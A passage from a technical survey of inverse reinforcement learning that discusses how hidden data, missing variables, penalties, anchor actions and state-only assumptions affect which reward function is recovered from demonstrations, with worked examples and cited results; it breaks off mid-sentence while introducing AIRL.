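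One response is to count only the visible part. Features that occur only in the hidden part then have no effect on the fit, and their weights are never learned. Bogert, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, average over what may have happened instead. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. In the expectation step, it uses the current weights to calculate the probability of each possible hidden stretch, given the visible part. It then averages the feature totals using these probabilities.
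2. In the maximisation step, it fits new weights to the averaged totals as if they were real data.

Suppose a driver's signal drops out at one junction and returns at another, and one of the two routes between them has a toll. If the current weights give the toll route a probability of 0.2, the expectation step counts 0.2 tolls for this trip. The maximisation step then looks for weights that match the visible tolls plus the fractional tolls from all the gaps. The two steps repeat until the weights stop changing. The result may be only locally best, so Bogert and colleagues restart from different weights and keep the solution with the highest entropy.

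Averaging over the possible routes through the gap adds no evidence about which one the driver took. If tolls occur only in that gap and both routes take equally long, the maximisation step will return the weight it started with, because that weight already gives 0.2 expected tolls. The same would happen with any other starting guess. The method needs either evidence of what happened in the gap, such as a longer journey time, or other trips on which the driver's choice about a toll is visible.

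In one simulation, a drone watched a fugitive cross a grid where forest hid some squares. Bogert and colleagues measured how much value the fugitive would lose by following a policy based on the learned reward. With up to 50 short trajectories, this loss fell to zero when they used expectation-maximisation but stayed well above zero when they dropped the hidden parts. An older method that avoids the gradient also reached zero, but it requires the same squares to be hidden every time. Expectation-maximisation still worked when the forest changed between trajectories.

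In a test on real demonstrations, a person sorted 24 balls into two bins, handling the 12 soft clay ones gently. Cameras recorded the movements but not the force of the grip. Gentle actions take longer, so the timing gave some evidence of the grip. Each method learned a reward from one run and used it to control a robot arm. When the method ignored the hidden information, the robot gripped every ball firmly and damaged 11. With the older method, it damaged five and dropped three. With expectation-maximisation, it damaged none and dropped one, the same result as when the researchers supplied the type of grip.

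Those two equal results came from different learned rewards. The weights for handling the two kinds of soft ball gently were 0.50 and 0.50 when the grip was supplied, but 0.37 and 0.01 when it was hidden. The weight of 0.01 was enough to produce the right action on this robot, though it was far smaller than the weights for sorting, which were between 0.10 and 0.19. It might not be enough on a robot more likely to drop a gently held ball.

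Summing over every possible hidden stretch takes a lot of computation when there are many gaps, as with intermittent GPS signals from vehicles. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019) instead calculates the probability of the visible data directly by solving systems of linear equations. The number of systems does not grow with the number of gaps, and the method outperformed conventional techniques on a real dataset.

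*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) uses a complete demonstration but few trajectories to compare it with, and these are the "observations" in the title. The comparison is necessary because, in the maximum-entropy model, the probability of a demonstration depends on the cost of the alternatives. Many methods generate alternatives by adding random variations to the demonstration. Mehrdad and colleagues instead compute the best trajectory under the current weights, add it to the comparisons, and change the weights to make the demonstration more probable. They accept a change only if the resulting trajectory moves closer to the demonstration in its features or its cost.

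On a simulated seven-joint arm with 37 features, this took 14 comparison trajectories, while two older methods needed 20 and 55. Under the true cost function, the resulting movement's cost was about 14 per cent higher than the best one's. After the researchers moved the obstacles and the goal, its cost was twice that of the supposedly best movement, although it avoided obstacles that that movement hit. Using fewer comparison trajectories reduces computation but does not help when the demonstration has gaps.

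### Variables missing from the record

A recording can cover every step and still omit something the agent knew. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure and do best on Treatment A, while the rest do best on Treatment B. Doctors always choose correctly, but the dataset omits blood pressure. Standard IRL may infer a reward that favours B, which makes the doctors appear wrong a quarter of the time. A system that maximised this reward would give B to everyone, including the patients who need A.

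The data fit both careless doctors and a missing variable. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are near-optimal and ask how much missing information this would require. They first fit one reward $\bar r(x,a)$ for all patients, using only the recorded variables. They then freeze it and add adjustments for each patient $i$:

$$r_i(x,a)=\bar r(x,a)+\sum_k\kappa(x,\mu_k)\,z_{i,k,a}$$

Each $\kappa(x,\mu_k)$ is a bump centred on one point in the space of recorded variables, and $z_{i,k,a}$ sets how much it adds to the reward of treatment $a$ for patient $i$. The algorithm looks for small values of $z_{i,k,a}$ that make the recorded treatments look close to optimal. The sum of their absolute values, averaged over patients, is the measure of missing information. The bumps have a fixed height because otherwise doubling the height and halving every $z$ would halve the measure without changing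 the reward.

Benac and colleagues tested the measure by deliberately hiding variables. Accuracy in the table is the percentage of actions the model matches, before and after the adjustments. For navigation, it covers only the regions where the hidden information affects the choice.

| Task | Hidden from the researcher | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
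| Navigation, one turn | One binary variable | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns | One binary variable for both turns | 59.6 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two turns | A separate binary variable for each turn | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
| Simulated cancer treatment | One weak predictor | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
| Simulated cancer treatment | Two of five variables | 91.7 | 97.2 | 0.91 |
| Simulated cancer treatment | Everything except time | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
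| Intensive care, low blood pressure | Nothing beyond what the hospital left out | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, low blood pressure | Everything except time and weak predictors | 55.2 | 90.7 | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, low blood pressure | Everything except time | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.66 |

The size of the adjustments depends on how much useful information is hidden, not on the number of hidden variables. Two turns that depend on the same hidden variable need no more adjustment than one turn, and giving the model weak predictors in the intensive-care data makes almost no difference. In the navigation and cancer tasks, the adjustments are also largest where the recorded variables fail to explain the choice, so a hospital can use them to find where its records may be incomplete.

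The accuracy after adjustment, about 90 per cent in intensive care, measures how well the model can explain past decisions, not how well it would predict new ones, because the algorithm fits each patient's adjustments to the treatments that patient received. The figure of 5.63 also depends on assuming that the doctors were right. A doctor's mistake, a personal habit and an unrecorded bedside observation can all require the same adjustment.

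## Which function does a penalty or bias term select?

When many reward functions fit the demonstrations, a researcher who needs a single one usually adds a bias term to pick it. The term can go into the learning objective or into the reward itself.

In the learning objective it is a penalty. The researcher looks for the reward $r$ that minimises

$$L(r)+\alpha\,\Psi(r)$$

where $L(r)$ measures how badly $r$ explains the demonstrations, $\Psi(r)$ is large for rewards that the researcher considers implausible, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty affects which reward comes out of the learning, but it is not part of that reward.

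The alternative is to write part of the reward by hand, as a fixed term $b(s,a)$, and learn only the rest:

$$r(s,a)=r_\theta(s,a)+b(s,a)$$

The fixed term stays in the reward and influences the agent in every later task. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) taught robot arms from demonstrations using the cost $c_\theta(x)+w_u\|u\|^2$, where a neural network computes $c_\theta$ from the state and $w_u$ is a fixed weight on the motor torques $u$. The torque term penalizes a given torque equally at every joint. If that is wrong, the network cannot correct it directly because its only input is the state. A designer could add a safety term in the same way, such as a large penalty for bringing the robot's hand near a person.

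Suppose the reward is $r=b+r_\theta$, where $b$ is a fixed bias term and $r_\theta$ can be any function. If the researcher penalises the squared size of $r_\theta$, the penalty equals $\|r-b\|^2$, so adding the bias term is equivalent to penalising the whole reward's distance from $b$. Without a penalty, $r_\theta$ can cancel $b$ entirely, so the bias term rules out no reward function.

Some methods instead penalize the agent's policy, as the entropy bonus in the softmax model does. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) studies a wide class of such penalties. Like the entropy bonus, these penalties rule out constant rewards but not potential shaping, so they do not determine a single reward.

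### Two features that always occur together

Suppose every road in a driver's records is either quiet with a sea view or noisy without one. The driver's reward for a road is the sum of $w_1$ if it has a view and $w_2$ if it is quiet. From the driver's choices we can infer how much the driver values the two together, say $w_1+w_2=1$, but not $w_1$ or $w_2$ separately.

Then tourists start visiting the coast, and the driver has to choose between a busy road with a view and a quiet road without one. The table shows what different selection rules predict.

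| Selection rule | Weights (view, quiet) | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squares | (0.5, 0.5) | Indifferent |
| Smallest sum of absolute values (L1) | Any non-negative pair that adds to 1 | None |
| Fewest non-zero weights | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | None |
| Smallest squared distance to (0, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.7) | Quiet road |
| Smallest squared distance to (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Road with a view |

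The last two rules each use a different reference, a guess at the weights made in advance. Both resulting sets of weights fit every recorded morning perfectly, but they give opposite answers to the new question.

More data of the same kind would not settle the matter. With $n$ recorded mornings and a reference $(\hat w_1,\hat w_2)$, a simple objective is

$$n\,(w_1+w_2-1)^2+\alpha\big[(w_1-\hat w_1)^2+(w_2-\hat w_2)^2\big]$$

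Let $s=w_1+w_2$ be the sum of the weights and $d=w_1-w_2$ their difference, and let $\hat s$ and $\hat d$ be the same quantities for the reference. The expression in square brackets equals $\tfrac12(s-\hat s)^2+\tfrac12(d-\hat d)^2$. Since $d$ appears nowhere else, the best choice is $d=\hat d$ for every positive $\alpha$ and every $n$. The best sum is $s=(2n+\alpha\hat s)/(2n+\alpha)$, which approaches 1 as the number of mornings grows. With the reference (0, 0.4) and $\alpha=1$, ten mornings give weights of (0.286, 0.686) and ten thousand give (0.300, 0.700). The extra mornings make the sum more accurate, but the difference stays at −0.4, its value in the reference.

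In any direction that the data do not constrain, the bias alone determines the answer, no matter how small its weight is or how many similar demonstrations the researcher adds. A prior over rewards behaves the same way.

If a few roads do separate the features, the evidence accumulates slowly. Suppose the data also contribute a weak term $0.0001\,n\,(d-d^*)^2$, where $d^*$ is the true difference. With $\alpha=1$, the estimate lies five sixths of the way from the truth to the reference after 1,000 mornings, and one twenty-first of the way after 100,000.

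Setting $\alpha$ to zero doesn't remove the bias either. If the researcher fits the weights by gradient descent, each step changes both by the same amount, because the fit to the data depends only on their sum. Weights that start at (0, 0) end at (0.5, 0.5), and weights that start at (0, 0.4) end at (0.3, 0.7), so the starting point acts as the reference. The toll weight in the previous section depended on its starting value in the same way.

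### Making the demonstrator's choices look decisive

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposed choosing the reward under which the demonstrator would lose most by departing from its policy for one step. With $a_1$ as the demonstrated action in every state, the rule is to maximise

$$\sum_s\Big(Q(s,a_1)-\max_{a\neq a_1}Q(s,a)\Big)-\lambda\sum_s|R(s)|,\qquad |R(s)|\le R_{\max}$$

Fischer (2012) describes the first sum as favouring rewards under which any single deviation loses a lot of value. Doubling the reward doubles this sum, so the reward needs a bound (lecture slides, Brown University, 2024). The second sum is an L1 penalty. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, it encourages a reward that is non-zero in only a few states, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a simpler reward.

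If each state has only two actions, the first sum is linear in the rewards, and each state contributes $g(s)R(s)$ for some fixed number $g(s)$. If the requirement that the demonstrator be optimal does not affect the solution, the rule sets $R(s)$ to plus or minus $R_{\max}$ where $|g(s)| > \lambda$ and to zero where $|g(s)| < \lambda$. Intermediate rewards are then possible only where $|g(s)| = \lambda$.

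In the two-state world, where state 2 earns 1 and state 1 earns 0, the better button's Q-value exceeds the other's by $0.9\,(R(2)-R(1))$ in both states, so the first sum is $1.8\,(R(2)-R(1))$. With $R_{\max}=1$, any $\lambda$ below 1.8 gives $R(1)=-1$ and $R(2)=1$. This is the true reward scaled and shifted, which doesn't change the optimal behaviour in a task that never ends. Any $\lambda$ above 1.8 gives zero reward in both states, which fits any behaviour.

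The rule selects a reward that strongly favors whatever was chosen, even when the actual preference was slight. If the driver takes the coast road because it is very slightly better, the selected reward will make the difference as large as the bound allows, and a planner using that reward may accept a long detour to stay on the coast.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, use a margin in a different way. Their reward is a weighted sum of features, and they look for the smallest weights under which each demonstrated path $y_i$ beats every other path by enough. In its simplest form, the problem is

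$$\min_{w,\zeta}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+\frac{C}{n}\sum_i\zeta_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\top f(y_i)+\zeta_i\ \ge\ \max_y\big[w^\top f(y)+L_i(y)\big]$$

Here $f(y)$ contains the total of each feature along path $y$. The loss $L_i(y)$ measures how far $y$ departs from the demonstration, for example by counting the places it visits that the demonstrator did not. The more a path departs from the demonstration, the worse it must score relative to it. The slack $\zeta_i$ permits violations of this requirement, and the constant $C$ sets how heavily they are penalized.

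With the margin, setting all the weights to zero incurs a loss, and the squared penalty splits the weight equally between features that always occur together. But the method assumes that a path very different from the demonstrated one is bad. If the demonstrator considers two very different paths equally good but shows only one, the margin still pushes the weights to make the other score worse.

Ratliff and colleagues suggest several ways to add what a designer already knows. The penalty can pull the weights towards a prior guess instead of zero, the loss can mark some actions as especially poor, and constraints can require, for instance, that one kind of ground cost at least twice as much as another. In one of their map tests, an example path that kept to the road and another that seemed meant to stay hidden led to clearly different routes in a separate region of the same map.

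### Pulling the cost towards a reference

Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, use a reference cost for every combination of state and action. Let $J^\pi(c)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ under the cost function $c$, and let $\pi_E$ be the demonstrator's policy. They choose $c$ to minimise

$$\alpha\,\|c-\hat c\|^2+\Big[J^{\pi_E}(c)-\min_{\pi}J^{\pi}(c)\Big]$$

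The expression in brackets is Lazzati and colleagues' measure of fit, which is the loss the demonstrator would incur if $c$ were its real cost. A version for demonstrators known to be optimal picks the cost nearest to $\hat c$ among those that make this loss zero.

In one experiment, a shop can hold 15 units and faces random demand averaging 10. The demonstrator overestimates the cost of holding stock and so keeps too little. Junca and Leiva set $\alpha=0.1$ and used a reference based on what an outsider might know about prices.

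| | Cost of ordering a unit | Cost of holding a unit | Sale price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True values | 3 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Values the demonstrator acted on | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Reference | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Learned | 3.4 | 2.3 | 14.1 |

The learned policy matched the best one except at the five highest stock levels, where it ordered one or two units. The learned holding cost was still more than four times the true one, and slightly worse than the reference. Someone who used the learned cost to decide whether to rent a larger storeroom could easily get the wrong answer.

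Optimal demonstrations do not correct a bad reference. When Junca and Leiva repeated the experiment with an optimal demonstrator and added random errors of up to 100 per cent to the reference, the learned cost moved further from the true cost as the errors grew. In another test, the demonstrator was again poor but the reference was exactly the true cost, so the learned cost necessarily approached the true cost as $\alpha$ increased from 0 to 0.5. The learned policy outperformed the demonstrator throughout and changed little with $\alpha$.

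The difference between recovering the cost and recovering the behaviour is clearer in a second environment, a grid with obstacles and goals. The reference marked a random half of the obstacles and a random half of the goals, and gave every other cell a cost of zero. With $\alpha$ at 0.001 or 0.005, the learned policy closely resembled the one learned without a reference, but the learned cost was visibly closer to the true map. The reference had changed the part of the cost that the behaviour barely constrains. This improved the cost because the reference correctly marked half of the obstacles and goals, but nothing in the demonstrations would have prevented a change for the worse.

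When the pull was too strong, the learned cost instead left out obstacles that were missing from the reference and rarely relevant to the demonstrations. Junca and Leiva leave open how to choose $\alpha$. Comparing predicted actions with the demonstrations would not be enough to choose it, because the actions hardly change at small values of $\alpha$.

### Smooth costs and simple rewards

A neural network can represent so many costs that penalising the size of its parameters does little to narrow them down, since equal changes to two parameters may have very different effects on the cost. Finn and colleagues' networks had between about 3,000 and 16,000 parameters in simulation. They instead penalised the way the cost changes along a trajectory:

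$$\sum_t\big[(c(x_{t+1})-c(x_t))-(c(x_t)-c(x_{t-1}))\big]^2$$

This expression is zero if the cost rises or falls at a constant rate, and large if it jumps about. A second penalty applies only to the demonstrations:

$$\sum_t\max\big(0,\;c(x_t)-c(x_{t-1})-1\big)^2$$

The term is meant to make the cost fall steadily as the demonstrator approaches the goal, although the formula as printed penalises only rises of more than one unit per step. It suits tasks that consist of reaching a target, but is less suitable if the demonstrator has to pass through high-cost states on the way.

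Finn and colleagues tested the penalties by removing one at a time in four simulated settings, which combined two tasks with two ways of starting the learning. The smoothness penalty helped in all four, and without it the robot failed to put a peg into its hole. The second penalty helped in three. They did not test the fixed effort term this way.

Even with the penalties, the learned cost did not always work in new situations. On a real robot, a cost learned for placing a dish in a rack succeeded every time it was reused for new positions. For pouring almonds into a cup, the policy learned together with the cost got about 85 per cent of them into the cup, but a new policy trained on the finished cost got in only 34 per cent. Finn and colleagues concluded that costs for complex skills tend to explain the demonstrations only locally.

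Other rules select the simplest reward that fits the demonstrations. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider a softmax agent whose reward can change over time, as when an animal explores, becomes thirsty and later goes home. Allowing a different reward at every step adds to the usual ambiguity. One of their rules picks a reward with the fewest changes. If several rewards tie, their algorithm may return any of them.

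In simulations where the true reward changed five times, the algorithm found 1.1 changes on average from 200,000 trajectories and all five from eight million. With less data, more rewards are compatible with the observed frequencies, so the rule selects a simpler one. A small number of inferred changes may therefore be due only to a lack of data.

Shehab and colleagues' other rule selects the reward with the fewest underlying features. They place the rewards for all time steps side by side as columns of a matrix and minimise its rank, which is the number of features needed to build every column. Rank is hard to minimise, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values instead. They learned a reward in an open grid and used it to plan in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with cells that tend to trap the agent. The table gives log-likelihoods for behaviour that is optimal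 under the true reward, and values closer to zero are better.

| Source of the policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---:|---:|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Reward with few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Reward with randomly drifting weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Reward that never changes | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Copy of the old policy | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The rule favoring few features transferred well. The two rival rewards did worse than copying the old policy in three of the four comparisons, so a poorly chosen reward can lose the advantage that inverse reinforcement learning is supposed to have over imitation. But the true reward in this test used only two features, which fits the rule's assumption, so the test doesn't show how well the rule would work if the true reward were more complicated.

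### The smallest reward that fits

For a softmax agent, the rewards that fit differ only by potential shaping, and a squared penalty is enough to choose one of them. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, select the potential $f$ that minimises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)+f(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[f(s')]\big)^2\Big]$$

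The outer average runs over the states and actions the demonstrator visits in the long run. The expression inside the square is the reward, so the rule picks the reward with the smallest mean square among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Exactly one of these rewards has that smallest value.

Solving this for the two-state world, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\sigma=1$, gives the following rewards.

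| Action | True reward | Smallest fitting reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Stay" in state 1 | 0 | −0.67 |
| "Switch" in state 1 | 0 | −0.17 |
| "Stay" in state 2 | 1 | 0.27 |
| "Switch" in state 2 | 1 | −0.22 |

Under the true reward, being in state 2 is worth 1 more than being in state 1, and pressing the buttons is worth nothing. The selected reward gives 0.45 for being in state 2 and 0.50 for pressing the button that leads there. It splits the credit between two things that always occurred together, much as the squared penalty did with the view and the quiet.

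If the buttons' effects are swapped in state 1, an agent with the true reward still moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.71. The probability is 0.50 with the reward selected by the least-squares rule, and 0.29 with the log-policy reward, which assigns all the reward to the buttons and so amounts to plain imitation. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state would have given the right answer here, but that assumption needs its own justification.

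Belomestny and colleagues state that their rule selects a representative without removing the ambiguity. They prove that their estimate of it becomes more accurate as the demonstration gets longer. In the two-state world, the estimate would converge to 0.45 for being in state 2, and extending the demonstration would not change that limit.

### Low rewards where the demonstrator never went

Many imitation methods learn a reward and a policy together. The reward is adjusted to separate the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner then adjusts its policy to collect more of that reward. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon added a general penalty $\psi(R)$ to this contest in 2016. As Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025), in *RIZE*, write it, the objective is

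$$\max_R\min_\pi\ \mathbb E_E[R]-\mathbb E_\pi[R]-\mathcal H(\pi)-\psi(R)$$

where the two averages are over the demonstrator's and the learner's visits, and $\mathcal H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the learner's policy. With no penalty, the reward could make any difference in visits arbitrarily expensive, so the learner would have to match the demonstrator's visit frequencies exactly. The penalty determines how much each kind of difference matters.

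A later method called IQ-Learn uses a squared penalty, $c\,(\mathbb E_E[R^2]+\mathbb E_\pi[R^2])$. Let $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ be the frequencies with which the demonstrator and the learner visit some state and action. Setting the derivative with respect to the reward there to zero gives

$$R=\frac{1}{2c}\cdot\frac{\rho_E-\rho_\pi}{\rho_E+\rho_\pi}$$

The reward is zero where the demonstrator and the learner go equally often, $1/2c$ where only the demonstrator goes, and $-1/2c$ where only the learner goes. At the fork described earlier, the demonstrator always goes left, so the room on the right gets the lowest possible reward as soon as the learner tries it, whether it contains a prize of 1 or a trap of −10.

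Some related methods fix the target values in advance, at +1 for the demonstrator's actions and −1 for the learner's. Karimi and Ebadzadeh instead let both values change during training. Of the four methods they compared, only theirs reached the demonstrator's level on a simulated humanoid with three demonstrations. On a four-legged robot, replacing either adaptive target with zero made the results worse. These experiments test imitation in an unchanged environment, where a reward that records where the demonstrator has been is good enough.

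A researcher can also add this pessimism deliberately by subtracting a fixed amount $\kappa$ from the reward of every state and action outside the data. As at the fork, the behaviour of an exactly optimal demonstrator sets no lower limit on these rewards, so no demonstration from the same starting states can show that $\kappa$ is too large.

Pessimism is useful when mistakes do more harm than missed opportunities. An agent that starts in the room and assumes the worst will leave with nothing. This avoids a loss of 10 if the room contains the trap, and misses a gain of 1 if it contains the prize. A squared penalty that pulls the unknown reward towards zero would make the agent indifferent between collecting and leaving. But pessimism doesn't help the agent choose when every available action is outside the data, because it lowers all their estimated rewards by the same amount.

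### Rewards that favour staying alive or ending early

Adversarial imitation methods also contain an implicit bias. They train a classifier $D$ to estimate the probability that a given state and action came from the demonstrator rather than the learner. The learner's reward is a function of $D$, such as $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive, or $\log D$, which is always negative. Although both increase with $D$, they are not interchangeable.

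The positive and negative versions of the reward aren't interchangeable if the learner's actions affect when the task ends. Most implementations give no reward after the end, which is equivalent to a reward of zero on every later step. Suppose the classifier has learned nothing and returns 0.5 everywhere. The positive version gives a reward of 0.69 per step, so with $\gamma=0.9$ a learner that finishes after five steps gets a discounted total of 2.84, and one that never finishes gets 6.93. The negative version gives a reward of $-0.69$ per step, so the learner does best by ending the task as soon as it can.

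For a walking robot whose run ends when it falls, the positive version rewards staying upright before the classifier has learned anything about walking. A good score here may come more from the bias than from the demonstrations. The negative version encourages the robot to fall over. If the task is instead to reach a goal, the positive version encourages the robot to linger just short of it.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Jeon and colleagues build on, uses the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a step came from the demonstrator. The reward can be positive or negative, and it is zero when the classifier cannot distinguish the learner from the demonstrator. Early in training, when the classifier easily recognises the learner, $D$ might be 0.2. The reward is then −1.39 per step, which gives the learner an incentive to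 end the episode early.

Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues addressed this bias in 2019 with Discriminator Actor-Critic. As Karimi and Ebadzadeh describe it, the method models the reward of terminal states, so the value of ending the task no longer defaults to zero. The demonstrations can then provide evidence about whether ending is good, if they include the end of the task.

In route planning, designers may want this kind of bias. Ratliff and colleagues require every step to have a strictly positive cost when they use fast path-finding algorithms, because otherwise a planner could collect unlimited reward by never arriving. This requirement builds in the assumption that the traveller wants to arrive, which is usually safe for a delivery but less safe for a drive taken for pleasure.

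## Can assumptions about the form of the reward make it unique?

A penalty ranks the rewards that fit the demonstrations, while a hard assumption rules out most of them in advance. If the assumption is strong enough, only one reward remains. For a softmax agent, the choice probabilities do not determine the potential, so the assumption has to fix its value in every state. Econometricians usually do this with an anchor action, whose reward they take as known in every state. Machine-learning researchers more often assume that the reward does not depend on the action.

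### Declaring one action's reward known

Write $a_s$ for the anchor action, which can differ between states. Besides its reward, the researcher must know the choice probabilities, the transition probabilities, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$. Kang sets out the recovery in three steps:

1. The choice probabilities give the differences between Q-values, since $Q(s,a)-Q(s,a_s)=\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)-\sigma\log\pi(a_s\mid s)$.
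2. The anchor gives the values. In the softmax model $\sigma\log\pi(a_s\mid s)=Q(s,a_s)-V(s)$, and writing out $Q$ gives
$$V(s)=r(s,a_s)-\sigma\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a_s]$$
Only $V$ is unknown. There is one equation per state, and because $\gamma$ is less than 1 there is exactly one solution.
3. The values and the differences together give every Q-value, and the reward is $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a]$.

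In Rust's bus study, replacing the engine is the natural anchor. Kang treats the replacement cost as a given part of the model. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) describes it as a coefficient to estimate after setting another reward to zero. In both versions, replacement costs the same at every mileage.

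In a two-state version, an engine is either new or worn. If the manager keeps the engine, it is worn next month, and if he replaces it, the bus has a new one. He replaces 2 per cent of new engines and 10 per cent of worn ones each month. Let $\gamma=0.9$ and $\sigma=1$, and set the reward for replacing to zero in both states. For a new engine, step 2 gives $V=0.9V-\log 0.02$, so $V=39.12$. For a worn engine, it gives $V=0.9\times39.12-\log 0.10=37.51$. Step 3 then gives a reward of 5.34 for keeping a new engine and 3.65 for keeping a worn one, so a worn engine appears to cost 1.69 more per month to run.

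Setting the reward for replacing to −4 in both states would lower every other reward by 4 too, which changes no choice in a task that never ends. The important assumption is that replacement costs the same in both states. Suppose it actually costs 2 more for a worn engine, which has less resale value. The table compares the two sets of rewards.

| | With the assumed anchor | Actual |
|---|---:|---:|
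| Reward for replacing a new engine | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for replacing a worn engine | 0 | −2 |
| Reward for keeping a new engine | 5.34 | 7.14 |
| Reward for keeping a worn engine | 3.65 | 3.45 |
| Worn engines replaced per month | 10% | 10% |
| Worn engines replaced per month if only reconditioned engines are on sale | 2.5% | 0.4% |

Both columns fit the records perfectly. In the last row, the replacement engines count as worn from the start, so both choices lead to the same state and only the immediate rewards matter. The wrong anchor then predicts about six times too many replacements. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with the wrong anchor still fits the behaviour perfectly, but its predictions for a changed environment may fail.

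Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit which choice probabilities the model can represent. For the same reason, no record of the manager's choices in this environment could show that the anchor is wrong. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as invoices and resale prices.

### Other ways to fix the missing numbers

Van der Laan and colleagues show that the anchor belongs to a wider family of assumptions. The researcher picks a reference policy $\nu$ and declares the average reward under it known in every state:

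$$\sum_a\nu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=g(s)$$

If $\nu$ always takes the same action in a given state, this is the anchor assumption. If $\nu$ takes all actions equally often and $g$ is zero, the rewards in each state must sum to zero. The family also includes fixing the value of the reference policy in every state. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that each assumption in the family leaves exactly one reward.

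Some of these assumptions look neutral but have strong consequences. In the two-state world with "stay" and "switch" buttons, requiring the rewards in each state to sum to zero gives 0.45 to the button that takes the agent to state 2 or keeps it there, and −0.45 to the other. This is the log-policy reward plus a constant, so being in state 2 is worth no more than being in state 1. The true rewards sum to 0 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, and a researcher would need to know this difference in advance to recover them.

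Measuring $g$ is the better option. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest using a separate dataset of recorded rewards for actions drawn from the reference policy. For the buses, this could be a set of repair bills.

We can answer some questions, like how the driver would respond to the toll, without normalisation. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the choice probabilities determine the difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. These choice probabilities also determine how the agent would respond if it lost some of its options. If the bus company forbids replacing new engines, both columns of the table give the same predicted behaviour. The anchor does affect the prediction when the company changes what an action leads to.

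### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the reward depends only on the state, the agent can prefer one action to another only because of where the actions lead. For a softmax agent,

$$\sigma\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=\gamma\Big(\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a]-\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,b]\Big)$$

Each choice therefore compares the values of possible next states. In the two-state world, the agent picks the better button with probability 0.71, so the left-hand side is 0.9 and state 2 is worth 1 more than state 1. Substituting these values into the reward formula shows that state 2 earns 1 more per step, which is correct.

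Unlike an anchor, this assumption can conflict with the data, because there is an equation for every state and pair of actions but only one unknown per state. The bus manager's choices for new engines imply that having a worn engine is worth 4.32 more than having a new one, while his choices for worn engines imply 2.44, so no state-only reward explains his behaviour. Both figures are also absurd, because the manager avoids replacing engines due to the expense, and a state-only reward cannot include the cost of an action. When the equations have no exact solution, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* suggests a least-squares fit, which makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible.

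Even when a state-only reward fits, it may not be unique. Suppose someone goes to one of two cafés every morning and one of two restaurants every evening. Their choices show how much they prefer one café or restaurant to the other, but not how cafés compare with restaurants. With $\gamma=0.9$, adding 9 to the reward of both cafés and subtracting 10 from the reward of both restaurants changes no choice, because each morning's extra 9 cancels the evening's discounted loss of $0.9\times10$. If this person later has to choose between a café and a restaurant, the original and changed rewards can give opposite predictions.

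The cafés and restaurants fail a condition about links between states. Two states are linked if, from some third state, one action can lead to the first and another action to the second. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. The cafés are linked to each other and so are the restaurants, but no café is linked to a restaurant. If the person could sometimes have breakfast at one of the restaurants, all four places would be linked.

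In deterministic environments, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that a state-only reward is unique up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. When outcomes are random, linking is not always enough. Suppose that, in every state, one action leads to B and the other leads to A or C with equal probability. All three states are linked, but adding 100 to the reward in C and subtracting 100 from the reward in A changes neither action's average reward, so the agent behaves as before. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that linking is enough if each state offers as many independent actions as it has possible next states. The example doesn't meet this condition because each state has three possible next states and only two actions.

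### Learning the reward and the shaping separately

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) applies the state-only assumption to problems too large to solve by writing out the equations. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train two neural networks, $g$ and $h$, and combine them into a score for each step:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

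The network $g$ is meant to learn the reward, while $h$ absorbs any potential shaping. As in other adversarial methods, a classifier $D$ learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from the learner's. AIRL builds it from the score and the learner's current policy $\pi$:

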